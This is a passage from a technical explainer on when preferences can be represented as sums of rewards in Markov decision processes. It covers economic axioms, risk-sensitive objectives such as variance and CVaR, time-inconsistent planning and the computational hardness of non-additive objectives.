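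In terms of utility, this means that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Putting t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t), which is at most 1. If γ(t) is always 1, the two mixtures are even coin tosses, and the agent does not care which of the two futures t precedes. The condition is then equivalent to additivity and gives the plain sum. A constant γ below 1 gives the discounted sum, and γ = 0 marks the end of an episode, after which nothing counts. Memorylessness corresponds to the same condition, except that γ(t) can be any positive number, including one above 1.

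The paper defines these preferences over histories of observations and actions, so the condition concerns only the agent's preferences and does not depend on the environment being Markov.

An agent that cares only about the end result, such as the final position in chess, can also have additive value. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that such preferences correspond to giving each state a number φ(s) and making each transition's reward equal to the change in φ. The rewards on any path from s to s′ then add up to φ(s′) − φ(s).

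### Earlier versions in economics

Economists had studied similar conditions decades earlier. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked which assumptions about an endless stream of consumption imply a preference for good things sooner. The best known is stationarity. As Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) state it in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, if two streams begin with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving the rest one period earlier does not change which stream is better. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. People who would wait the extra day in the second case but not in the first violate stationarity.

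Stationarity has the same form as memorylessness, but Koopmans applied it to deterministic consumption streams. Stationarity alone does not produce a discounted sum. Bleichrodt and colleagues also need trade-off independence, which means that later consumption does not affect how the agent trades consumption today against consumption tomorrow. Together with some technical conditions, these two assumptions give exactly the discounted sum.

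Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, assumed that past consumption does not affect preferences between gambles on future consumption. He derived the affine form U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y) nearly forty years before Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Here c is current consumption, y is the stream that follows, and B(c) is a discount factor that may depend on current consumption. To make B(c) constant, Epstein also had to assume that fixed later consumption does not affect preferences between gambles on the first two periods.

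| Work | Condition | Value of a first step and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ), m(t) > 0 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) |
| *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* | Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(τ), 0 ≤ γ(t) ≤ 1 |
| Epstein | Future independent of the past | v(c) + B(c)U(y), 0 < B(c) < 1 |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues, after Koopmans | Stationarity and trade-off independence | u(c) + ρU(y), 0 < ρ < 1 |

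Multi-attribute utility theory, which Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa helped to develop, deals with outcomes that have several components, such as the price and safety of a car. Utility is additive under a condition called additive independence, which means that the agent cares only about the probabilities for each component, not about which values occur together. Suppose each of the next two years will be rich or poor. In one gamble, a coin toss makes both years rich or both poor. In the other, the toss decides which year is rich and which is poor. Each year has an even chance of being rich in both gambles, so an agent with additive utility must be indifferent between them. Someone who wants to be sure of at least one rich year prefers the second gamble. Epstein calls this preference an aversion to correlation, and his more general form allows it.

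Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a condition of this kind, together with memorylessness, can replace their additivity axiom. They could not apply the older theorems directly, because those theorems assume that every combination of components is possible, and in a decision process many transitions cannot follow one another.

### Preferences that a Markov reward cannot express

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that memorylessness is reasonable in a Markov world because, if the current state is enough to predict the future, it should also be enough to compare possible futures. But predicting the future and valuing it can require different information.

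A tourist returns to the same hotel every evening. On the first day, they would rather visit the museum than the park. After a day at the museum, they would rather go to the park, because a second visit to the museum is worth less. The hotel, the museum and the park are the same on both days, so the state "at the hotel" is enough to predict what each trip will be like. Habits can have the same effect. Someone who has never drunk coffee may prefer tea at breakfast, but prefer coffee after a month of drinking it daily. In both cases the past reverses the ranking of futures. Changing the multipliers doesn't help, because a multiplier can make the whole future count for more or less but can't change how possible futures are ranked.

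A sum of rewards can also fail to represent a preference for fairness over time. Suppose Ann and Ben share a car with one front seat, and their father wants each of them to have it once, on Monday or on Tuesday. Giving Ann the seat earns reward *a* on Monday and *a′* on Tuesday, and giving it to Ben earns *b* and *b′*. The two fair schedules are worth *a* + *b′* and *b* + *a′*, and the two unfair ones are worth *a* + *a′* and *b* + *b′*. Each pair has the same total, *a* + *b* + *a′* + *b′*, so the fair schedules cannot both be worth more than both unfair ones.

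*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can represent. One has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the other two optimal, because a Markov reward determines the best actions one state at a time. In another, the agent may move in any direction on a grid as long as it always moves in the same one. If up and right are both best in every cell, then a policy that goes up in some cells and right in others is just as good.

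"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not always make such a task expressible. A linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. For a set of acceptable policies, its constraints use the occupancy measures of those policies and of policies that differ from them in a single action. The reward must make all the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse.

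Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies within a set became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to a few contrived cases. The result is weaker evidence of how often they matter in practice, because people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random. And if the goal is a single deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for doing what the policy prescribes and −1 for anything else always makes it optimal.

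One of the paper's counterexamples, a task that requires a certain action in a state the agent never reaches, is weaker than the others. No reward can make a policy that takes this action better than one that differs only in that state. But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* argues that the two policies produce the same histories, so an agent that cares about what happens has no reason to prefer either. The task with two different actions is a real problem for the reward hypothesis because it violates temporal γ-indifference.

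### Putting the past into the state

The usual reply is that the state left out relevant history. If Tuesday's state records who had the front seat on Monday, the father can give a reward of 1 for a change of passenger and 0 otherwise, and both fair schedules get a higher total reward than the others. The tourist's state can include the number of visits to each place, and the coffee drinker's can include recent consumption.

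Reward machines, introduced by Toro Icarte and others, do this systematically. A reward machine is a finite automaton that runs alongside the process, updates a small memory when relevant events occur, and outputs the rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the reward at a later event is 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, so the machine only has to store which metal the agent collected. Adding the machine's memory to the state makes the reward Markov again, so standard algorithms apply.

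In principle, this works for every preference that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. In the extreme case, the state contains the whole history, and the reward is the utility that step t adds to history h, u(h·t) − u(h). The larger state can require much more computation, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that a reward of this kind may be impossible for any agent with limited memory to compute.

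If the state may contain anything, as this reply allows, every preference that satisfies the four conditions is additive, and calling it additive gives no further information about it. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the dependence on the modeller's choice of state explicit by defining preferences relative to a particular system of states. The substantive claim would be that a state sufficient for prediction is also sufficient for valuation, and the father with the two children is a counterexample. He is not irrational, because he meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions if he gives each fair schedule a utility of 1 and each unfair one a utility of 0. Additivity over a given set of states is therefore an assumption about what the agent cares about, and rationality does not require it.

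Enlarging the state does not help when a preference violates independence. An agent that maximises the mean minus the variance prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0, but it also prefers a sure 0 to a coin toss between 10 and 0. No expected utility gives this ranking, so no expected sum of rewards does either, however much the state records. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes a similar example to a failure of temporal γ-indifference and suggests enlarging the state. A larger state can make the best policy in the example Markov, and some reward will then make that policy optimal, but no reward will reproduce the agent's whole ranking of policies.

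Constraints on averages cause the same problem. Suppose a delivery firm wants as much profit as possible, provided that its parcels are on average no later than promised. Plan A earns 100 and delivers on time, plan B earns 300 and delivers an hour late, and plan C earns nothing and delivers an hour early. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if it has to use C for half its parcels, it prefers B for the other half, since the average delivery is then on time and the average profit is 150 instead of 50. This switch from A to B violates independence. The linear program for occupancy measures can include such limits, so the firm's best policy can still be computed efficiently.

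## What goes wrong when a non-additive value is optimised step by step?

An agent that maximises E[√W] meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so its goal is perfectly rational. Backward recursion can still give it the wrong plan. In the 0-or-96 example, the agent first receives 0 or 96 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble that pays 10 or 0. With square-root utility, the four deterministic policies have these scores:

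| Policy | Utility after 0 | Utility after 96 | E[√W] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble only after 96 | 2 | 10.047 | 6.023 |
| Always take the sure 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Always gamble | 1.58 | 10.047 | 5.81 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 1.58 | 10 | 5.79 |

After a first payment of 0, the sure 4 has utility √4 = 2, and the gamble has expected utility ½√0 + ½√10 ≈ 1.58. After a first payment of 96, the sure 4 brings the total to 100, with utility 10, and the gamble has expected utility ½√96 + ½√106 ≈ 10.047. The square root is almost a straight line between 96 and 106, so an agent that already has 96 cares mainly about the average payment, which is 1 higher for the gamble.

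Backward recursion starts with the second stage. The state there does not record the first payment, so a recursion on the original states can only compare the second-stage payments by themselves. The sure 4 scores 2 and the alternative scores 1.58, so the recursion chooses the sure 4 in every case. The resulting plan scores 6 instead of 6.023. The mistake lowers the certainty equivalent from 36.28 to 36, or by less than 1 per cent.

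The error can be more serious under other utilities. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2008), in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, list the probability of reaching a target among the popular objectives for Markov decision processes. Suppose the agent owes 100 and only cares whether it can pay. After a first payment of 96, the sure 4 always covers the debt, while the gamble covers it half the time. But the second stage alone never yields 100, so a recursion that ignores the first payment assigns both actions the same value. If it breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, the chance of paying the debt drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

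When the value is an increasing utility of the total reward, these failures require chance. If every policy leads to one certain total, the utility ranks the policies in the same order as their totals, and the ordinary recursion for sums finds the best one. The tourist's preference for variety is not a utility of the total, and it can mislead a recursion even when nothing is random. For utilities of the total, a little chance late in the process is enough to cause a failure. If the first payment were certain to be 96, the best policy would be to gamble, which requires no memory, but the recursion that ignores past rewards would still take the sure 4.

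### Past rewards and other branches

The proof of the Bellman equation relied on two properties of the expected total: past rewards don't affect which continuation is best, and a better continuation never lowers the total. Marthe and colleagues turn these into two requirements that an objective must meet if backward recursion is to optimise it in every decision process. The first, translation, is that adding the same sure amount to two gambles never reverses their ranking. The second, independence, is essentially von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition of the same name, with the other branches of the process as the common third gamble.

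| Objective | Can a sure amount reverse a ranking? | Can another branch reverse a ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | no | no |
| E[√W] | yes | no |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes |
| Conditional value at risk | no | yes |

An agent that maximises E[√W] needs to know what it has received so far, but it can then plan for each branch separately. With the last two objectives, the best action in one branch can depend on what would have happened in branches that the process did not take.

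An example from Defourny and colleagues shows how this defeats backward recursion. The agent makes two choices and then receives −1, 1 or 10. It wants the highest expected return, subject to at least an even chance that the return is positive. The first choice leads to one of two middle states, A and B, each of which offers a risky and a safe action:

| State and action | Expected return | Chance of a positive return |
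|---|---|---|
| A, risky | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| A, safe | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, risky | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| B, safe | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The best deterministic plan starts with an action that leads to A with probability 0.2 and to B with probability 0.8. It then takes the risky action in A and the safe one in B, for an expected return of 1.12 and a 52 per cent chance of a positive return. From A, that chance is only 20 per cent, far below the limit. The plan is acceptable because the agent seldom visits A and the chance from B is above the limit. The other first action leads to A with probability 0.6. With the same choices in A and B, the chance of a positive return would then be 36 per cent, which is below the limit.

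So whether the agent may take the risk in A depends on how likely it is to reach A. Backward recursion has to choose the action in A before the first action, when that probability is not yet fixed. One solution is to impose the limit separately in each middle state, which guarantees that the whole plan respects it. A deterministic agent must then take the safe action in both states, and its expected return falls from 1.12 to 0.92.

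### Memory and coin tosses

Derman and Strauch's construction shows that memory is unnecessary for maximising an expected total, but it helps with square-root utility. In the 0-or-96 example, the best policy depends on the first payment and scores 6.023, while no Markov policy, even a randomised one, scores more than 6.

The gap can be much larger when variance matters. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example in which an agent wants the highest expected total reward with zero variance. At the start, it can stop with nothing, or go on and receive 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it goes on, it then chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 1, in a state that does not record the first reward. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the other value second, so its total is always 1 and has no variance.

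A Markov policy cannot do this because its second action is independent of the first reward, so the variation in the first reward always remains in the total. It can get zero variance only by stopping at the start, with a total of 0. Memory therefore raises the best total attainable with zero variance from 0 to 1. The Markov counterpart of the policy with memory takes the second reward of 1 at random, half the time. It has the same expected total of 1, but a variance of ½.

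Choosing actions at random can also help. In a one-stage example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, action *a* gives a reward with mean and variance 0, and action *b* gives one with mean and variance 1. The agent wants the highest mean with a variance of at most ½. A deterministic agent has to choose *a*, so its expected reward is 0. If the agent chooses *b* with probability p, and *a* otherwise, the mean is p. The expected square of the reward is 2p, because under *b* it equals the variance plus the square of the mean, 1 + 1. The variance is therefore 2p − p², which reaches the limit of ½ when p = 1 − 1/√2, so the agent can raise its expected reward from 0 to about 0.29.

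Defourny and colleagues find a similar gain in their example. If the agent takes the safe action in A and randomises in B, choosing the risky action with probability 5/12, the expected return rises from 1.12 to 1.32. Randomising also means that imposing the limit in each state lowers the expected return much less, since the agent can then take exactly the risk that each state allows. The expected return under that rule is 1.29, close to the best possible.

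These gains come from the limits. If an agent maximises the expected utility of its total reward, a coin toss between two policies scores the average of their scores, so it can't beat the better one. A coin toss also doesn't help an agent that maximises the mean minus the variance, because the variance of a mixture is at least the average variance of its parts. In the one-stage example, this agent would score p − (2p − p²) = p² − p, which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between.

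In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's mean-variance problems, an agent that can choose actions at random needs to know only the current state, the time and the total reward so far. A deterministic agent can also benefit from remembering events that don't affect the reward. In another of their examples, the process passes at random through one of two states before the agent chooses between *a* and *b*. Neither state affects the rewards, but a deterministic agent can use the early event in place of a coin toss by choosing *b* only after the less likely state. The best policies are also harder to find, since Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that these problems are NP-hard.

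### Plans that the agent later abandons

A plan that requires memory can still be time-consistent. The agent with square-root utility plans to gamble after receiving 96, and it still prefers to gamble once it has the 96, as long as it counts its total from the start. It would switch to the sure 4 only if it forgot the 96 and applied the square root to later payments alone. The same is true for every utility of the total: E[U(W)] is an average over the possible histories, and the best plan maximises each history's part of that average separately, so the agent has no reason to change the plan when it learns which history has occurred.

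An agent ranks plans by the mean payoff minus the variance of the payoff. It can decline a lottery and get 0, or accept it and get 0 or 4 with equal probability. If it wins, it can throw away 3 of the 4.

| Plan | Possible totals | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Accept and keep any winnings | 0 or 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Accept and throw away 3 after a win | 0 or 1 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |

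At the start, the best plan is to accept the lottery and throw away most of any winnings, because this brings the two outcomes closer together. After a win, no uncertainty remains. Keeping the money then scores 4 and throwing away 3 scores 1, so the agent now prefers to abandon its plan. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note more generally that a decision maker who wants a small variance may seek losses after unexpectedly large early rewards.

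In *Who Are I*, a survey of time inconsistency, He and Zhou (2021) trace the problem to two features of an objective. The first is a nonlinear function of an expectation, such as the squared mean in the formula for variance. At the start, that mean includes the branch in which the lottery pays nothing. After a win it no longer does, so the objective changes. The second is dependence on the date at which the agent evaluates the objective.

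The second feature appears in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which began this line of research. The paper studies a consumer who faces no risk and weights future pleasures by how far away they are. For example, someone might give full weight to a reward today, half weight to one next year and 40 per cent to one in two years. Offered 10 next year or 15 the year after, they plan to wait for the 15, since 0.4 × 15 = 6 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. A year later, the choice is between 10 now and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, and they take the 10. Strotz proved that the consumer always keeps to the original plan only if the weights fall by a constant factor per period, as with an ordinary discount factor. The consumer maximises a weighted sum at every date, so adding rewards does not guarantee time consistency when the weights move with the present.

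### Commitment and consistent planning

Strotz described three ways to behave when plans are inconsistent over time. Someone who does not notice the problem keeps replacing the old plan with whatever now looks best. Strotz called this person a spendthrift, and later authors use the term "naive". Someone who notices the problem can either commit in advance by removing the later choice, or plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

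In the lottery example, the naive agent accepts, expecting to throw away 3 if it wins, but then keeps the whole 4. By its own standard at the start, this is the worst of the three plans, with a score of −2. An agent that can commit signs a contract to give up 3 after a win and scores 0.25. A consistent planner foresees that it would keep the money, so it compares −2 for the lottery with 0 for declining, and declines.

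Committing to a plan gives the best score as judged at the start, but it gives up the freedom to react to anything the plan left out. Strotz thought this explained why people don't commit themselves more often. They are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open. He also gave examples of people who pay to commit themselves, such as savers who accept low returns in schemes that lock up their money. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used.

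A computer program can commit to a policy by storing it and following it. But many controllers work with a rolling horizon: they compute a new plan at every step and carry out only its first action. According to Defourny and colleagues, this is a common way to optimise objectives of this kind. If the controller applies the objective afresh to the remaining steps each time, it behaves like the naive agent.

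Consistent planning does not require the agent to commit to a plan in advance. It restores a form of backward recursion, in which the agent chooses each action taking its later choices as given. The result is an equilibrium between the agent's successive selves, in which no self can gain by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. The agent loses some value under its original objective, 0.25 in the example.

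Economists developed this idea into a theory of games between a decision-maker's present and later selves. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) extends the theory to continuous time, where a system of linked equations replaces the single Bellman equation. *Variance strikes back* (2025) applies it to several players who each dislike variance, so each plays a game with both the other players and their own later selves.

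None of the three agents is clearly the best. He and Zhou argue that no common standard exists for comparing them, and cite work by O'Donoghue and Rabin in which people who foresee their own impatience act too early and end up worse off in the long run than naive people. In the lottery, too, the naive agent never ends up with less money than the consistent planner, because the naive agent ends up with 0 or 4 and the planner always ends up with 0.

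Defourny and colleagues are more critical of the objectives themselves. They question whether an agent should base its decision on events it already knows will not happen, such as losing a lottery it has just won. This criticism is strong when the process runs only once, but weaker when the branches stand for many real cases. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a manufacturing process that deposits material on components, where the maker wants a lot of material on each one but also wants the components to be alike. If one component has received too much, removing some is sensible because the other branches are real components that it should match.

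### Greedy choices by tail risk

The 0-or-96 example shows why an agent can't optimise the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, one step at a time. At the 50 per cent level, CVaR is the average over the worst half of runs. Those are the runs that begin with a payment of 0, since every run that begins with 96 ends higher. If the agent gambles after the 0, those runs end with 0 or 10, and the CVaR is 5. If it takes the sure 4, the CVaR is 4. Always gambling is therefore an optimal policy.

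An agent that looks only at the second stage reaches the opposite conclusion. It takes the sure 4 because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes pay 0. Remembering the first payment does not help, because adding a first payment of 0 leaves the second-stage payments unchanged. The agent's error is to average only the worst half of the outcomes that can follow a 0. Runs that start with a 0 are already the worst half of all runs, so every outcome that can follow a 0 counts towards the CVaR.

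Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, give an example with a much larger loss. In each of two steps, the agent either loses 5 for certain or takes a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The aim is to maximise the CVaR of the total at the 10 per cent level. In the last step, the gamble has a CVaR of −10, so the greedy agent chooses the certain loss of 5. Given that choice, gambling in the first step would make the total 95 or −15, with a CVaR of −15, while taking the certain loss in both steps makes the total −10. The greedy agent therefore never gambles and loses 10.

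If it gambled twice, it would end with 200 in 81 per cent of runs, 90 in 18 per cent and −20 in 1 per cent. The worst tenth of runs consists of the 1 per cent at −20 and another 9 per cent at 90, so the CVaR is (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79. (Zhou and colleagues' table has 7.9, which leaves out the division by 0.1.) Gambling in only one fixed step is worse than not gambling, so improving the greedy plan one step at a time never leads to this one.

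This matters for distributional reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its mean. An agent could use these distributions to pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that the estimated distributions assume the current policy, so they become incorrect as soon as the agent changes its later actions. Fixing this problem would not be enough, because in Zhou and colleagues' example the greedy agent fails even though the estimates for the last step are exact.

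A different measure, usually called dynamic or nested CVaR, does allow a recursion. It applies CVaR at every step to the next reward plus the nested CVaR of what follows. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that in general the greedy method optimises neither nested CVaR nor the CVaR of the total, which they call static CVaR.

Their proof uses a lottery that pays nothing if two chance events both go badly and 1 otherwise. If each event goes badly with probability 0.3 and the CVaR level is 20 per cent, the lottery pays nothing in 9 per cent of runs, so its static CVaR is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. Its nested CVaR is 0. After a bad first event, the second goes badly with probability 0.3, so the worst fifth of the remaining outcomes all pay nothing and the CVaR at that point is 0. The first event also goes badly with probability 0.3, so the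 CVaR at the start is 0 as well.

In one version, the agent must choose at the start between the lottery and a sure 0.01. The greedy method correctly calculates the lottery's CVaR as 0.55 and chooses the lottery, whereas the nested measure favours the 0.01. In another version, the agent must enter the lottery but can leave with 0.01 after the first bad event. At that point, the worst fifth of outcomes from staying averages 0, so the greedy method leaves. Its plan has a static CVaR of 0.01, compared with 0.55 for staying. The best policy here needs no memory, so the failure comes from how the greedy method chooses actions, not from a lack of information about the past.

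Replacing the static measure with the nested one changes the goal. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that the nested measure compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step, which is why it gave a lottery with a 91 per cent chance of success a value of zero. Lim and Malik show that the nested measure can be too optimistic in other problems.

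Another approach keeps the static measure but adjusts the level from state to state. In the 0-or-96 example, the right level after a payment of 0 would be 100 per cent. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, report that several algorithms relied on such a decomposition until later work showed that it can miss the optimal policy. They also note that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among Markov policies, which may not include the best one. Static CVaR generally has no Bellman recursion on the original states, but adding the accumulated reward to the state allows one.

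## How much harder does the computation become?

An agent that includes the accumulated reward in its state can optimise many non-additive objectives by backward recursion, but this augmented state may take an enormous number of values. Complexity theorists study whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. They measure how an algorithm's running time increases with the length of its input. Here the input is the description of the states, actions, probabilities and rewards, including every digit of every number.

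An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If the power is 3, doubling the input's length multiplies the time by at most about 8. An exponential algorithm may take twice as long with each additional state or step.

### The additive benchmark

Additive problems can be solved in polynomial time whether the horizon is finite, the rewards are discounted, or the objective is a long-run average. For the discounted case, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that linear programming takes time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the probabilities and costs.

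Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that all three problems are P-complete. This means they are among the hardest problems with polynomial-time algorithms, and using many processors in parallel probably can't speed them up much. Without randomness, parallel computation helps a great deal. The processors can find the best two-step paths, join them into the best four-step paths, and so on, so ten rounds cover 1,024 steps.

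For finite horizons, the polynomial bound holds only if the number of steps is not enormous compared with the size of the model. Backward recursion makes one pass per step, so a horizon of a billion takes a billion passes, even though the number has only ten digits. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no exact method can avoid this problem in general. When the input gives the horizon in digits, deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems exponential-time algorithms can solve and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. One obstacle is that a value that halves at every step needs another binary digit each time, so its exact value after a billion steps has about a billion digits. Approximation can still be fast, as shown by the method whose running time grows with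 the logarithm of the horizon.

The hardness results for non-additive values hold without such long horizons. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's constructions, the number of steps never exceeds the number of states.

### Arbitrary utilities

If value can be any function of the trajectory, just writing it down takes a separate number for every trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, a lock with 50 switches that the agent sets one after another has 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. If one combination is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, finding the right one by looking up values means checking half of them on average, because a wrong combination gives no hint about the others.

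If the whole table of utilities is the input, backward recursion over histories takes time roughly proportional to the table's length. That is polynomial in the size of the input, so the optimisation is not hard in the formal sense, and the only difficulty is that the table is too long. But optimisation can be hard even when the model and the objective both have short descriptions. Examples of such objectives are the variance of the total reward and the chance that the total exceeds 100.

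### NP-hardness and the size of numbers

Suppose we want to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. We can easily check a proposed division by adding up each group, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds an equal division, or shows that none exists, for every list. A list of 50 numbers has 2^49 possible divisions.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. NP includes many scheduling and routing problems for which no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm despite decades of work, so most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no such algorithm. This belief, usually written P ≠ NP, is unproven.

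A problem is usually proved NP-hard by a reduction, which quickly translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then also solve the known one quickly.

The division problem is NP-hard, but only because the numbers can be large. With 50 numbers of at most 100 each, the difference between the two groups always lies between −5,000 and 5,000. A program can go through the list and keep track of which of these 10,001 differences are possible. With 50 numbers of 30 digits each, there can be as many as 2^50 differences, although the input is only 1,500 digits long. The tracking method is pseudopolynomial, because its running time depends on the size of the numbers and not just on how many digits they have.

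A problem is strongly NP-hard if it remains NP-hard when all its numbers are small. Unless P = NP, such a problem has no pseudopolynomial algorithm either.

### Zero variance and balanced numbers

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the division problem to prove that optimising mean and variance together is NP-hard. They ask whether some policy has an expected total of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. Their proof needs only the special case of whether any policy has zero variance.

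The construction turns a list of n numbers into a process with n + 1 steps. At the first step, a coin toss either ends the process with a total of 0 or sends the agent along a chain of n states, one for each number. In each state, the agent chooses whether to add that number to its total or subtract it. Since half of all runs end with a total of 0, the variance of the total is zero only if every run through the chain also ends with 0. The agent can achieve this exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums.

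With the list {3, 1, 2}, the agent can add 3 and subtract 1 and 2. Its total is then 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the variance is zero. With {3, 1, 1}, the chain can end only with 1, 3, 5 or their negatives, and the variance is lowest when it ends with 1 or −1. If the agent adds 3 and subtracts both 1s, for example, its total is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the variance is ¼.

The coin toss is essential because without it, an agent that always added would always total 5 and have no variance. The toss creates a second branch whose total is fixed at 0, and the agent has to match that total. If the goal were instead to maximize the expected total, the problem would be trivial, because adding every number is best.

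The proof applies to policies with and without memory. Nothing random happens after the coin toss, so the agent can decide in advance what to do in each state of the chain and gains nothing from memory.

### A harder case without memory

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove a stronger result for Markov policies. The proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about variables that are either true or false. An instance of 3SAT is a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, of which at least one must hold. For example:

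- x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is true.
- x₁ is false, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is false.

The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values meets all the conditions. Here, making x₁ true and the other two false meets both.

The corresponding process starts at random, either ending immediately with a total of 0 or moving to one of the conditions, with every outcome equally likely. At a condition, the agent picks one of the three alternatives. It receives 1 if that alternative requires its variable to be true and −1 if it requires its variable to be false. The process then moves to a state for that variable, where the agent chooses a final reward of 1 or −1.

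The variance is zero only if the final reward always cancels the one before it. An agent with memory can always choose the opposite reward, but a Markov policy must choose one final reward for each variable. Choosing −1 means setting the variable to true, because −1 cancels the 1 from a "true" alternative, and choosing 1 means setting it to false. The policy can therefore get a total of 0 from every condition exactly when these truth values meet all the conditions.

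In the example, the policy chooses a final reward of −1 for x₁ and 1 for the other two variables. From the first condition, it picks "x₁ is true" and gets 1 − 1 = 0. From the second, it picks "x₂ is false" and gets −1 + 1 = 0. If it picked "x₁ is false" instead, it would get −1 − 1 = −2. Randomising doesn't help, since a random final reward would sometimes fail to cancel the earlier one.

All rewards in this process are −1, 0 or 1, so the problem is strongly NP-hard. Finding the best Markov policy appears to be harder than finding the best policy overall, even though Markov policies are a small subset of all policies. Mannor and Tsitsiklis see no reason to consider Markov policies further, since policies with memory perform at least as well. A designer might still have to use a Markov policy if the controller can't store the accumulated reward.

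Missing information makes additive problems hard too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the best policy is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) when the agent observes nothing, and PSPACE-complete when it observes part of the state. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and its hardest problems are probably harder than any in NP. The Markov agent in the 3SAT process similarly can't see the part of the augmented state that it needs.

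### The chance of staying within a budget

Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, consider a traveller going from Copenhagen to Kyoto. Even when delays are random, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the plan with the lowest expected travel time. But the traveller may want a plan that takes at most 15 hours with a probability of at least 0.9. The probability of staying within a limit is the expected value of a utility function of the total that equals 1 within the limit and 0 beyond it.

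As with the debt of 100, the best action can depend on the running total. In Haase and Kiefer's example, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6, again with equal probability. It stays within the budget with probability ¾ if it takes the sure cost after a 1 and gambles after a 3, but with probability ½ if it always makes the same choice.

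When the objective is the chance of staying within a budget, even evaluating a fixed policy is hard. Suppose a project has 50 stages, and each stage costs either a given amount or nothing, depending on a separate fair coin toss. The expected cost is half the sum of the 50 amounts. The chance of staying within the budget is the number of subsets of those amounts whose sum fits the budget, divided by 2^50, so computing it exactly means counting those subsets.

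Haase and Kiefer prove that this kind of evaluation is PP-complete for processes that never return to a state. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether a randomised polynomial-time computation outputs yes at least half the time. PP contains NP and is probably much larger.

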